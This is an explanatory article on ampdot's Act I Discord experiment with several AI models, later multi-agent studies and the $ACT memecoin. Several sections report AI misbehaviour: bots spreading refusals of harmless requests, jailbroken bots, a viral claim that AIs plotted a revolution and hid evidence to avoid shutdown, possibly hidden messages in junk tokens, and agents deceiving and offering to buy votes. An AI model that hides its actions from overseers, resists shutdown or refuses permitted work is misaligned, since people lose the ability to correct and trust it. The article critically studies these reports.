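# Act I, ampdot's Discord experiment with many AI models, and the $ACT memecoin

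## What was Act I, and how did it work?

Act I was an experiment in which people and many AI language models talked with each other in shared channels on Discord, a group-chat platform. The pseudonymous researcher ampdot started it in August 2024 on the invite-only server of the Cyborgism community. This group of researchers, centered on another pseudonymous figure, janus, studies language models largely by talking with them at length. In October 2024, other people launched a cryptocurrency token named after the project, "Act I: The AI Prophecy" ($ACT).

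The fullest public account of the experiment is ampdot's fundraising page on Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects, together with ampdot's answers to readers' questions beneath it. The page is a promotional appeal for money, but there is no better source for practical details such as which bot ran on which model, how many people took part, and what the experiment cost.

ampdot's complaint was about the usual way of testing AI systems. A researcher submits a fixed set of questions and an assistant answers them. ampdot thought this too contrived to predict a future in which many AI systems, under the control of different owners, deal with people and with one another. Act I was to treat people and AIs as "coequal members" of one community: any member could choose whom to talk to, start a conversation, or drop out of one, and several could write at once. The appeal refers readers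 to an essay by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris that makes the case for studying language models from the outside, through what goes in and what comes out.

"Coequal" needs some discounting. People picked the models, wrote the prompts that turned them into characters, and removed bots that had gone quiet.

### The people

By ampdot's account, the project grew out of a single AI character, a "pro-social AI entity" they were developing. ampdot wrote that both they and the entity felt it should have friends and "grow up with other AIs" rather than in a sterile environment. Chatting on Discord does not change a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so any growing up had to happen in the text of the conversations. ampdot also wanted to publish selected conversations that would enter the training data of later models and encourage cooperation between humans and AIs.

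Before Act I, ampdot led an independent commercial lab with four full-time employees. The lab worked with an education startup called Super Reality to build the precursor of Chapter II, the software that most Act I bots ran on. ampdot writes that they moved away from commercial work as they began to take the risks of misaligned AI more seriously.

ampdot also had a link to MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI alignment research with mentors, but it was looser than the appeal first implied. A MATS organiser wrote to Austin Chen of Manifund to object to two phrases. The organiser said that ampdot was a "trainee", not an alumnus, because they had completed only the first phase of the Winter 2022 programme, and that their "shadow participation" in 2023 was collaboration with that year's Cyborgism scholars and mentors. ampdot changed the wording and apologised for any confusion.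 They say their mentor had offered them a formal place, which they turned down so that a colleague with fewer credentials could have it.

janus was, in ampdot's words, the "number one human member". The Cyborgism wiki's page *Janus* traces the name to a Discord server of the research collective EleutherAI in 2020, and credits janus with Loom, a tool for exploring many alternative continuations of one text, and with mentoring at MATS in 2023. Their best-known work is the essay "Simulators" (2022), whose vocabulary Act I's members used all the time. ampdot was teaching janus to modify and add bots, and reported that for several weeks Act I had been janus's main way of using language models at all. Other members included Garrett Baker and Matthew Watkins, who wrote a widely read post on "glitch tokens", odd strings that make models misbehave. ampdot and janus recruited many of the rest from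 Twitter.

### The models

A language model predicts what comes next in a text, a word or piece of a word at a time. A developer first trains it only to do this, on an enormous amount of writing. The result is called a base model, and it continues documents rather than following instructions. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation selections from the work* gives an example from janus's early experiments. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like the output of a Python program running a sort command than when it read "sort the following list". A document containing the second prompt might equally well continue with a person sorting the list badly.

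An instruct model is a base model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and answer as a helpful assistant. Most people have only used this kind. The further training also teaches the model to decline some requests, and a reply that declines to do or continue something is called a refusal.

When a model of any kind writes a reply, it can draw only on its training and its context, which is the text the software gives it for that reply. In Act I, the context was mostly recent chat history.

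The last term is simulacrum, a character that a model plays because its prompt sets up that character. "Simulators" by janus compared a language model to the laws of physics, which can govern an agent or a rock but are neither. In plainer terms, Scott Alexander's *Janus' simulators* (2023) described the model as putting on a mask to suit the context, and assistant training as fixing one mask in place, that of a helpful, harmless and honest helper. On this view the assistant is a simulacrum too, and a bot's descriptions of itself, including those written by Act I's bots, are part of the performance.

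Act I mixed both kinds of model on purpose. ampdot gave the line-up in the appeal and in a reply to an anonymous question.

| Bot | Underlying model | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Instruct |
| Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | Instruct |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | Instruct |
| I-405 | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct (Meta) | Instruct |
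| H-405 | Hermes 3 405B (Nous Research, built on Llama) | Instruct |
| Keltham, January | Claude 3 Opus | Character on an instruct model |
| Arago and the other characters | Llama 3.1 405B base (Meta) | Character on a base model |

Keltham comes from the web novel *Project Lawful*, and Arago is François Arago, the nineteenth-century French scientist. Other developers created the characters Ruri, Aoi and Tsuika. The table is a snapshot. The appeal listed Keltham among the base model simulacra, the later reply listed Keltham as running on Claude 3 Opus "at time of writing", and ampdot said the AI membership changed often. They also had access to GPT-4's base model, but did not use it here because they found Llama's base model much better for their purposes. Hermes 3 reached Act I a week before its public release.

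These models all date from 2024, and later ones have long since surpassed them. Among the project's risks, ampdot listed the possibility that behaviours of GPT-4-level models might not carry over to the next generation. Some of the original models are also harder to access now. According to the researcher Antra Tessera, Anthropic has announced the end of general API access to Claude 3 Opus, but keeps the model available to subscribers to its chat site and to researchers whose applications it approves.

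### One exchange, step by step

ampdot published little about the workings of Chapter II beyond remarking that it made it very quick to develop and try out new bots. The Cyborgism wiki's entry on Act I fills in some of the rules, at second hand, through Solana Compass' *Act I : The AI Prophecy*, a directory page about the coin. For the rest, the nearest published design is ChapterX, a later framework for running language models on Discord. It comes from Anima Labs, a non-profit research institute in San Francisco that janus and Antra Tessera founded in 2025.

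ChapterX may descend from Chapter II, but this is a guess. Neither of Anima Labs' two descriptions of ChapterX mentions Chapter II, and there is no record of shared code. The guess rests on the similar names and on the people involved. janus worked on both projects, and Antra Tessera, who now hosts the ChapterX code, asked to get involved in a 2024 post under ampdot's appeal.

According to the wiki entry, a member called a bot by writing its name or replying to one of its messages. (ampdot wrote that members could start conversations at any point, but neither account explains how a bot would have done so without a prompt.) The bot's software then collected recent messages from the channel, up to some limit, so it left out the oldest messages in a long chat. It also left out any message that began with a period, which let people post messages the bots wouldn't see. Some bots, including the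 Claude ones, could process images.

How Chapter II stored and arranged this history is not public. Anima Labs' *Connectome Ecosystem* explains that ChapterX doesn't store the history but fetches it from the channel each time someone calls a bot, so editing or deleting a message on Discord changes the next context. The sample settings in Anima Labs' *ChapterX* allow for the last 400 messages.

The software then has to turn a group chat into something that a model can continue. Commercial interfaces mostly expect two parties, a user and an assistant, so a channel with six speakers doesn't fit them well. In what ChapterX calls prefill mode, the software writes out the conversation like a script, with each speaker's name and a colon before each message, and ends with the bot's name and a colon. The model writes what comes next, and the software posts it to the channel under that name. ChapterX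 also has a chat mode that uses the standard two-party format. It is unknown which mode Act I used for Claude and Gemini. The characters on Llama's base model would have been hard to run without something like the script, since a base model has no assistant role and can only continue a document.

This invented example assumes the script format throughout. Nora and Ben share a channel with two bots. Sonnet is an instruct model, and Arago is a character on a base model. Nora asks Sonnet for the opening line of a ghost story. Using the name calls the bot, so the software sends the model the recent script, ending in "Sonnet:". The model continues the script by declining to write anything frightening and offering to try a cosy mystery instead. Ben then tells Nora, in a message starting with a period, that he bets Arago will be braver. The period keeps the message out of both bots' contexts, but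 Nora can still read it. Ben then replies to one of Arago's earlier messages with "Your turn."

Arago's context now contains Nora's request, Sonnet's refusal and Ben's two words, and it ends in "Arago:". Nobody has trained the base model to avoid ghost stories, so a story is a quite plausible next line. A second polite refusal is also plausible, because another speaker in the script has just declined. If Arago writes the story, then the next time somebody calls Sonnet, Sonnet's context will contain its own refusal followed by Arago's story, and the model will have to write something that follows from both.

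This last step made Act I distinctive, because each reply became part of the context of every other bot that anyone later called in the same channel. One model's habits could then show up in another's writing, even though the chat was the only link between them. ampdot reported that refusals spread from bot to bot this way.

Some features are confirmed only for ChapterX. A researcher can change a bot's settings for one channel by pinning a message there, or choose exactly which stretch of history the bot receives. Starting a Discord thread from an old message creates a second version of the conversation from that point on. The software also keeps a full record of each call, with the Discord messages, the request to the model and the response. Comparable records for Act I would show exactly which text led to which reply, but ampdot's list of what the project still needed included a system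 for logging prompts and outputs for later analysis.

### Scale and limits

Act I had "roughly 20-30 people", according to ampdot, who said that three or four were active on a typical day, often in several threads at once and for hours at a time. At one point, ampdot and janus were bringing in about two new people a day. The host community's own rules required two moderators to approve each newcomer.

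According to ampdot, Act I had no unattended loops between AIs. Bots could and did call one another, but people were around. History did not carry over between channels, so Claude 3 Opus had no access in one channel to what it had written in another unless someone pasted it in.

Act I had reached Discord's limit of 50 bots on a server, and ampdot had begun removing older, inactive ones. It also kept hitting model providers' caps on requests, even on Anthropic's highest publicly documented tier. ampdot believed they were the largest user of Llama's 405B base model at the provider Hyperbolic. They expected logs of 15 to 45 gigabytes a day or more. That much data for three or four people makes sense only if the logs store a bot's whole context again at every reply. ampdot hoped to move eventually from Discord to Matrix, an open chat protocol.

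### The money

The same repetition explains the running costs. Providers charge by the token, the word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes, and the model processes the full context again for every reply. With a 20,000-token context, 10,000 short replies use more than 200 million tokens. ampdot budgeted $1,500 a month for "hundreds of millions of tokens", not counting Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which both companies supplied free through research programmes.

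When ampdot posted the appeal, they had $3,000 of credit card debt due on 14 September 2024 and could not pay for food and housing. The first $3,000 would keep Act I going past that date. At $6,000, the appeal would also cover a month of ampdot's living expenses, and at $10,000 it would fund more members, both human and bot. With $30,000, ampdot would rent processors for experiments on the models' internals, such as using control vectors to shift a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it runs. With $60,000, they would buy processors and host Llama's base model themselves. Donors soon paid off the credit card debt.

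Early on, ampdot and Chen disagreed about whether Act I was eligible for EA Community Choice, a funding round for community-building work in effective altruism that topped up donations from a matching pool. ampdot had entered the project in the round. Chen liked the proposal and was happy for Manifund to support it as technical AI safety research, but he removed it from the round because he doubted that an invite-only project for a few people counted as community building. ampdot replied that Act I drew in people whom AI safety seldom reached, such as anonymous Twitter users skilled at steering language models, and that it was about as large as a small AI safety hackathon. Chen reinstated it, writing that he had not realised how much of Act I consisted of people talking to each other and to AIs rather than taking part in a research study.

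The appeal's initial goal was $5,000, which had risen to $15,000 at one stage. The total raised is unclear. ampdot's public ledger on Manifund shows withdrawals of $64,822. Most of that money was probably for Act I, the only project for which the ledger records incoming donations, but the itemised gifts total $1,270, including $1,000 from one donor. The withdrawals may also have covered living expenses, which were openly part of the appeal, so they don't show how much was spent on research. They also exclude the $ACT tokens that holders of the coin gave ampdot. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, turned ampdot down for funding, and ampdot planned to apply again that October.

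### What came after

ampdot intended the Discord project to be the first of several. They spoke of new instances with other rules for joining and with aims other than the first one's, which they described as finding emergent behaviour through "high levels of antifragile chaos". Whether any of these opened is not on public record, and neither is an end date for the original.

The approach continued after the 2024 project ended. Anima Labs still studies models in Discord communities where several of them talk with people and with each other. Antra Tessera and janus have also added more formal work, including a public archive of 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about the prospect of their own retirement.

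## What did participants report the models doing?

Most of the first-hand reports come from ampdot, who listed three general patterns and four individual episodes on Manifund. ampdot called these a few of many, and warned that individual episodes give only a "slice of life" and miss longer-term trends. janus and other members wrote more about what the Discord server was like than about particular events. A few more stories appeared on Twitter and the news site Decrypt.

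### Refusals and borrowed personalities

The first pattern started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which declined some requests. ampdot reported its refusals "infecting other agents". The bots that began refusing included characters running on Llama's base model, which Meta had not trained to refuse anything.

ampdot reported that Sonnet's refusals made some other bots less likely to refuse. These were "jailbroken" agents, meaning ones that someone had already coaxed out of their usual refusals. ampdot wrote that they became "more robust to refusals" and attributed this to their "observing and reflecting on Sonnet's refusals", but did not name the bots or describe their reflections.

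The second pattern was that some agents were, in ampdot's words, "adopting the personalities of other agents", and ampdot gave two examples. One, base models picking up Sonnet's refusals, overlaps with the first pattern. In the other, Gemini 1.5 Pro, an assistant model, picked up behaviours from the base models, but ampdot did not specify which ones.

### Bots that took themselves for one agent

As a third pattern, ampdot reported that bots running on the same underlying model, "especially Claude Opus", saw themselves as one "collective agent" and believed they shared "consciousness and intention". They did so even though they had different names and prompts and nobody had told them they shared a model.

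ampdot did not say which bots were involved. If Keltham was among them, it was stepping some distance outside its part as a character from a novel. It is also unclear whether the bots themselves wrote about "consciousness" or whether the word is ampdot's summary of what they wrote.

### I-405's breakdowns

I-405, the bot on Llama's instruct model, sometimes wrote what ampdot called seemingly random "junk" tokens, strings of words and fragments with no evident meaning. ampdot reported that the bot could then "snap back into coherence" on its own.

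ampdot thought there might be more to the junk than noise. They wrote that it had "possible stenographic content" which other language models "seem to be able to interpret". The word they wanted was almost certainly "steganographic", which describes a message hidden inside something that looks innocent. ampdot gave no example of what the other models took the junk to mean.

In a separate episode, the Arago character, a Llama bot, invoked Opus, a Claude model, to make another Llama bot, I-405, coherent again. Arago may have done this just by writing Opus's name. According to ampdot, the episode showed that "multiple heterogeneous agents can cooperate to make each other more coherent". They called it an example of "collective mutual steering and memetic dynamics", where "memetic" refers to how ideas and habits spread by imitation.

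I-405 was also central to a story that ampdot's list omits. In 2024, Decrypt relayed an account by the Twitter user @liminalbardo of a vote on whether to delete I-405 and of Gemini's distress. "Distress" here describes Gemini's messages. Deleting I-405 would have removed a bot from a Discord server without affecting the underlying model, which Meta had published for anyone to download.

### A debate and a dispute

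ampdot described Claude 3.5 Sonnet "attempting" to moderate a debate between I-405, one of Meta's models, and "a base model simulation of Claude Opus", meaning a base model imitating Claude 3 Opus. ampdot did not say what the debate was about or how it ended.

The last of the four episodes was a dispute between two people, janus and ampdot, who settled it "quickly and amicably" using the marker "ooc". ampdot glossed this as "out of context", though in online role-play it usually stands for "out of character". The marker signals that a message is separate from the current scene or argument. ampdot noted that the technique was "originally developed to steer Claude".

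### What it was like to be there

janus described Act I as a "highly natural" setting. People talked about their lives, coordinated projects and fixed bugs in the Discord, and the AIs were simply part of that. The group had its own social dynamics, memes and incidents, and by janus's account these went on around the clock.

In janus's view, this revealed and tested the models' personalities and strengths in ways that better reflected the complexity of the world. Members found out which models had "incredibly high emotional intelligence", which ones noticed nonsense or were disturbed by it, and which were prone to unstable states and how to help them. Some models set off "explosions of complexity" when they interacted. Others fell into what janus called attractor states, patterns that a conversation tends to settle into and has trouble leaving. Some clung to being an AI assistant even where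 nobody expected it, while others seemed "delighted to participate in a social ecosystem".

The models in that passage are unnamed, so readers can't tell which one had the emotional intelligence and which one clung to the assistant role. janus was more interested in the group than in its members, and called "the ecosystem as a whole" the most general object of "study and play". They found it far more interesting than any human online community they had belonged to.

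Other people left shorter comments on Manifund, many while donating. A participant called MB3 came closest to janus's point, writing that Act I taught "a lot" about the models' personalities that "doesn't come through in the regular chats" between one person and one model. Theia Vogel called Act I one of the best environments for exploring "llm textual embodiment" and said it was getting better every day. When ampdot asked for notable discoveries, Vogel promised to post something on Twitter later.

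The participant Textural Being called ampdot's and janus's work "groundbreaking" and "world leading". Textural Being had learned by talking to the models and the other people, and by watching others do both. Garrett Baker, whom ampdot listed as a member, was less enthusiastic, calling what Baker had seen of ampdot's work "pretty interesting, and novel in the grand scheme of things".

Scott Viteri mostly argued for Act I's value rather than describing what the models did. If training data matters more than architecture in the development of a mind, Viteri wrote, then a place where supportive people and language models live alongside each other would be the best existing environment in which to raise a "pro-social" model. Viteri imagined an alien asking about humanity's efforts to align AI, "Have you tried treating the AI well?", and called Act I the obvious answer. Viteri also valued Act I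 for attracting people whom ideas about AI alignment seldom reach, including artists and musicians.

### How the reports reached the public

Because Act I was invite-only, outsiders mostly followed it through screenshots and stories on Twitter. Many donors had evidently come from there, and some said openly that they found the project entertaining. One called Act I both cutting-edge research and "literally the most entertaining content on twitter", and wanted to watch the AIs chat live on the streaming site Twitch. Another donated because the project was "too good of a content generator" not to. Some screenshots contain warning-sign emojis, which ampdot said marked failures in the system.

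The two most widely seen stories that ampdot cited came from AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, a Twitter account that publicises the dangers of AI. One post, which had 240,000 views by ampdot's count, read, "We are witnessing the birth of AIs evolving their own culture." The other, with 120,000 views, said that AIs in a Discord had plotted a revolution, lost their nerve, and then tried to hide the evidence so that humans would not shut them down.

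ampdot pointed Austin Chen of Manifund to both posts as examples of Act I's public value, and described them as "adapted to educate the public". The posts are therefore retellings for a general audience. The headline of the second does not say which bots took part or what they wrote, and it supplies a motive for the supposed cover-up. The revolution is also missing from ampdot's own list of patterns and episodes.

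Decrypt's article followed the posts and brought the story to readers of technology and cryptocurrency news. ampdot told the site about cultural development among the AIs. They had used similar language on Manifund, predicting that significant information would come to be encoded in Act I's "cultural DNA". They meant this partly as a practical problem, since the AI members changed often and newcomers needed a way to learn how things worked without asking somebody.

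Longer write-ups were scarcer. Ivan Vendrov called Act I one of the most interesting lines of research and doubted that existing institutions would do it well. But Vendrov found the state of the research hard to follow and asked for write-ups as good as janus's "Simulators". ampdot replied that patterns would become clearer to members as the project went on, and that they wanted to pay one person's living expenses for a month to help distil them.

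Another commenter, Lun, asked whether more money would mean more public results, and suspected that the free access to models came with rules against disclosure. ampdot said the only such restriction applied to GPT-4's base model, which Act I was not using. They instead blamed practical limits, such as caps on requests and a lack of good logging tools.

In 2025, people on the forum LessWrong discussed chatbot personas that seemed to recruit users to act on the personas' behalf. A comment quoted in *into the spiralverse* argued that similar things had existed earlier. Its list of likely ancestors included Act I, Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that alarmed users in 2023, and LaMDA, the Google model that the engineer Blake Lemoine publicly called sentient in 2022.

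## How much do these reports show?

ampdot's case for Act I was that the form of a test limits what a researcher can find with it. On Manifund, they objected that a fixed set of questions gives researchers "special status". Only they can open a topic, change it or leave. They never learn what a model does when another model interrupts it, or when five speakers are talking at once. ampdot wanted to see such behaviour on a chat server before it turned up elsewhere on a larger scale.

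Other researchers have since made a similar complaint. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, write that most evaluations of AI agents "look like exams". Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, argue that safety tests rarely put agents in messy social settings. They also defend working from single cases, since one concrete counterexample is enough to show that a system can fail, even though showing that it is robust takes a lot of evidence.

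By that standard, Act I could show quite a lot. One complete transcript of a bot on Llama's base model refusing a harmless request would prove that such bots can refuse. But ampdot's reports mostly make claims that a single transcript can't establish. "Infecting" is a claim about what caused the refusals, and "especially Claude Opus" is a comparison between models.

### What the record leaves out

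ampdot's appeal contains no dataset and no counts. It doesn't give the number of refusals before and after Sonnet joined a conversation, or the number of Opus bots that claimed a shared mind. It links to individual posts about events that ampdot found interesting, and the public mostly saw screenshots that members had picked for the same reason. Suppose the bots write 10,000 replies in a month and one reply in a thousand looks uncanny. Members then have about ten uncanny replies to post, and nobody on Twitter sees the other 9,990.

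A screenshot also leaves out the bot's prompt and most of its context, and someone may have asked for this behaviour much earlier in the conversation.

It is also hard to tell how much people steered the conversations. Decrypt described "minimal supervision", while ampdot wrote that there were no unattended loops between AIs. Both can be true if nobody directed each exchange but somebody was usually around. ampdot's statement matters more for judging the evidence, because a person who calls a bot by name decides which bot speaks next and which conversation continues.

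Even people who are present can misjudge whether agents are acting on their own. Shapira and colleagues describe two agents on Discord that seemed stuck in an endless exchange. The owner of one panicked and shut it down. It turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages and making them write more.

ampdot reported no control condition, such as the same bots in the same channel without Sonnet. They did see the general problem. On Manifund they wrote that most of the project's risk of failure lay in not getting its insights to other researchers, and they wanted to archive the logs for "offline quantitative and qualitative analysis". They hoped to pay somebody to help with the fuller write-ups that Ivan Vendrov had requested. They also avoided coining acronyms or buzzwords, so as not to popularise findings that people could misuse. Some two years after the appeal, a commenter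 called Travis Raveling was still asking what had emerged, and offering to help write it up.

### Spreading refusals

The simplest explanation for the spreading refusals is imitation, as in the invented ghost story exchange, where Sonnet's refusal made a second one more plausible. If so, ampdot's report would be correct, because refusals would pass from bot to bot through the chat, but no bot would need to be persuaded of anything.

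Experiments on pairs of agents suggest that this sort of imitation is common. In *Echoing* (2025), Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues ran more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents with assigned roles, mostly in commercial transactions. Agents dropped their role and mirrored their partner in up to 70% of cases, depending on the model and the setting. The problem appeared once conversations reached seven or more turns. Making agents reply in a structured format cut the rate to 9%.

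The layout of the chat history seems to matter a lot. In the tests in *SPASM* (2026), agents often slipped into their partner's role when the software joined all the messages end to end. A different way of presenting the history to each agent eliminated the problem. Act I's base model characters probably received something close to the first layout, a running script, so it would be surprising if they had not picked up each other's habits.

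Llama's refusals could have another explanation, though, which would make ampdot's report wrong. Llama's base model learned from web text that probably included many refusals copied from chatbots, so it may occasionally refuse even when the chat contains no earlier refusal. Members who had just watched Sonnet refuse would be quicker to notice when Llama did too.

With full logs, a researcher could tell the two apart. They would run the base model a hundred times on the exact context that came before one of these refusals, then repeat the test with Sonnet's refusal deleted, and again with a helpful reply of similar length in its place. If the model refuses 40 times with Sonnet's refusal there and 5 times without it, Sonnet's example accounts for most of the refusals. If it refuses about 5 times in every version, ampdot saw a coincidence.

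A further version could put Sonnet's words under a human member's name, to check whether it matters who refused. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from social psychology between informational conformity, in which a person treats other people's answers as evidence about what is right, and normative conformity, in which the person goes along in order to fit in. Up to five of the six models tested showed tendencies towards both, and measurements inside the models suggested that the two have different mechanisms even though they look alike from outside. So it is plausible that Act I's bots conformed to the group, but a transcript would not show which kind of conformity it was.

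ampdot's other observation about refusals, that they made some jailbroken bots less likely to refuse, is harder to assess. If the same cause can push bots in opposite directions, every outcome fits the theory unless somebody predicts beforehand which bots will go which way. Imitation does offer a prediction, which is that a bot should follow its own recent messages more closely than it follows Sonnet's. A bot with a long run of defiant messages in its context would stay defiant, and the same bot with those messages removed would start refusing. If that happened, there would be no need to suppose, as ampdot did, that the bots were "reflecting" on Sonnet's refusals.

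### Bots that claimed to be one agent

ampdot wrote that nobody had told the Opus bots that they shared a model. That may be true of their prompts, but the chat could have told them anyway. Members talked about models constantly, and one of the bots went by the name Opus.

Training could also be the cause. Anthropic trains its models to answer as Claude, so two bots that have both said they are Claude could easily go on to write that they are the same. Another possible cause is style, if Opus treats text that sounds very like its own as coming from the same speaker. Or Opus may simply tend to write about merged minds with any partner that plays along.

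Shapira and colleagues recorded a case in which a software detail confused an agent called Flux. Flux saw its own earlier Discord messages tagged with its user ID and took them for the messages of a second Flux. It concluded that the two were "the same agent in two session contexts" or copies of one workspace, and began posting its own source code to compare. The confusion lasted about six minutes. Someone who saw only a screenshot might have thought Flux had discovered another copy of itself, but the logs made it possible to trace the confusion to the software.

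The same experiment included two agents, Doug and Mira, that both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a Discord channel. In the exchanges that Shapira and colleagues quote, the two agents treat each other as separate colleagues. Mira asks, "Should I be more like Doug on filesystem requests?" These exchanges don't refute ampdot's report, because the agents ran on a much later Opus than Act I's and each had files setting out its own name and personality. They do suggest that sharing a model isn't enough by itself to stop agents from treating each other as separate.

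To find out what is enough to make an Opus bot claim to be one with another bot, a researcher could set up new channels with invented names and no talk of models, and give the Opus bot different partners. These would be a second Opus bot, Gemini, a base model imitating Opus (which Act I already had), and an Opus bot whose messages another model had reworded. If Opus claims to be one with Gemini as often as with the second Opus, the claim is a general habit. If it claims to be one with the imitation but not with the reworded Opus, the cue is style. If it makes no such claims in any of these channels, the original bots had probably picked up the idea from the chat.

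The researcher could also ask the bot which of four other speakers shares its model, and compare its score with the 25% expected from guessing. Success would show that the bot can recognise text from its own model, but not that the bots shared "consciousness and intention".

### The argument on LessWrong

In September 2024, LessWrong readers argued about janus's circle in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *gpt o1* (2024), a post about a new OpenAI model. Mowshowitz had written that the group's worldview amounted to a claim that trying to keep human control over highly capable AI was both immoral and doomed.

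One commenter, who admitted to not knowing the group well, offered a more sympathetic reading. The commenter suggested that the group thinks a base model contains many possible characters, and that assistant training damages them to force one into shape. The group would rather influence models by talking with them, as one might befriend a person instead of brainwashing them. In this reading, Act I would be an attempt to socialise the models. It would give people practice they could use on later models, and add a record of the results to those models' training data.

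The commenter thought there was a lot of truth in this, but that it might come across as "delusionally anthropomorphic". Someone answered that it did, and asked whether anyone involved had tried to falsify the idea or made a bold bet on it. A reply cited Act I's own list of risks, including one about the next generation of models. That isn't much of a bet, because ampdot didn't say what result would count as losing.

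The sympathetic commenter also objected that the group sees too much agency in the characters a model plays and pays too little attention to the process that produces them. They expected that describing a model as a simulator of characters would stop being accurate as AI became more capable. The objection hardly weakens the reports about refusals and borrowed personalities, which concern what models write in a group. It is a stronger argument against the hope that friendly conversation could align a far more powerful system, because what people learn about a character may not apply to the system producing it.

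A more cynical commenter agreed that socialising models might produce useful training data, but saw little reason to expect more. They suspected people in the scene of wanting a mystical account to be true, and wrote that badly leading prompts were not especially rare there. They cited no conversation from Act I, so their criticism of the community isn't direct evidence about the experiment. But leading prompts are a particular hazard in a shared chat, because if one member muses about a hive mind, that message becomes a leading prompt for every bot called next.

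The plan to put the record into training data also creates a problem for research. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play a "naming game", in which randomly paired agents each chose a word and were rewarded if the words matched and penalised if they didn't. They argued that shared conventions emerged spontaneously. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that an observer couldn't distinguish this from models reproducing their training data. If that data includes Act I's conversations, a later model that claims to share a mind with other models may just be repeating them.

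*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) addresses the related problem that different social processes can lead to the same behaviour. It removes the suspected mechanisms from a simulated society to see what happens to the society's norms. Deleting Sonnet's refusal from a context would be a small version of the same test.

### Two later experiments

*Agents of Chaos* is the closest later counterpart to Act I. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing and trying to break six agents on two Discord servers. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They could do far more than Act I's bots, because they had email accounts and lasting memory and could run commands on their own virtual machines. People still started most of the agents' actions. Shapira and colleagues linked raw logs for their cases but did not try to estimate how often failures happen.

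One of their cases supports ampdot's report about refusals. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned that the requests followed a pattern of manipulation, and Mira promised to refuse them in future.

So one agent's refusal can make another more cautious, though here the refusing agent gave reasons, and both agents ran on the same instruct model. The researchers found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted. Refusals in Act I could also be lost, because a bot could no longer read a refusal once it scrolled out of its context, unless the bot had since repeated it.

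Akkil and colleagues made a comparison that Act I lacked, between models interacting only with copies of themselves and the same models in a mixed group. They ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days each, with ten agents in each town. Four towns used a single model each, a different one in every town, and the fifth mixed all four models. All five towns had the same roles, starting conditions and rules, which banned theft, violence and arson. The table gives the percentage of agents' actions that broke these rules.

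| Model | Own kind only | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.04% |

Grok's drop is the most striking result, and it fits ampdot's broader claim that a model's behaviour depends on its company. But the comparison is imperfect. All the agents in the Grok town died within four days, so the 4.6% comes from a short and violent period. Claude's increase amounts to three violations, all by one agent.

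Akkil and colleagues also describe the mixed town inconsistently. They credit a "low-violation majority" with restraining Grok, but elsewhere say the Claude agents held out against a "high-violation majority". Their counts support the first description, because two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations. They ran each town several times and found the overall patterns consistent, but the figures come from one run of each. They make no causal claims.

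Akkil and colleagues' audit of the agents' talk weakens one of the Act I stories, the supposed revolution. An AI classifier flagged 28 deceptions in the mixed town, but they could confirm only 12 from the records. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, yet only two such deals went through across all five towns. AI agents evidently propose many more schemes than they carry out, so Act I's revolution may have been only talk.

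### Newer models

ampdot's worry that the findings would not outlast GPT-4-level models has a mixed answer. The borrowing of behaviour did carry over. Shekkizhar and colleagues found mirroring at a rate of 32.8% even in advanced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and more reasoning did not reduce it. The 2026 experiments found agents influencing each other in much richer settings than a chat channel, though in the simulated town the influence sometimes improved behaviour.

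The report about Opus bots identifying as one agent has less support. Flux's confusion came from message tags, and Doug and Mira got along as two individuals. None of these studies tested whether models can read meaning into another model's junk text, or whether one bot can talk another back into coherence, so ampdot's account is still the only evidence for those claims.

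## How did the $ACT memecoin arise, and what became of it?

By October 2024, Act I was well known on parts of Twitter, which made its name useful to memecoin traders. A memecoin is a crypto token whose price depends on attention rather than a product or revenue. Traders wanted coins with an AI story because one called GOAT had just taken off after Truth Terminal, an AI account on Twitter, promoted it.

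$ACT appeared on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a token on the Solana blockchain in minutes by choosing a name and a picture. CoinDesk's price page dates the launch to 19 October 2024. ampdot did not launch the coin, and news reports refer to the people who did only as "developers".

The coin had no technical connection with the Discord project. According to Solana Compass, $ACT has no app or program of its own, and its holders get no vote or share of fees. In *Another community victory?* (2024), Nancy, a writer for the crypto news site PANews, reported that traders saw $ACT as an "infrastructure" coin because they thought isolated AI agents would need somewhere like Act I to meet each other and people. Nancy also wrote that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had funded Act I. In their appeal on Manifund, however, ampdot did not mention this backing and wrote that they had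 no other funding beyond help from friends with food and housing.

### What the early sellers earned

A Pump.fun coin starts with a billion tokens and a price close to zero, so the first buyers can get a large share for very little. According to ChainCatcher's *Data* (2024), which relies on the wallet-tracking service Lookonchain, $ACT's developers paid 4 SOL (Solana's own currency), or roughly $670, for 126 million tokens, about an eighth of the supply. They sold 52.4 million through several wallets for about $1.25 million. Then, around 1 November, they sold another 34.2 million in a single transaction for about $730,000, and the price fell by 52%.

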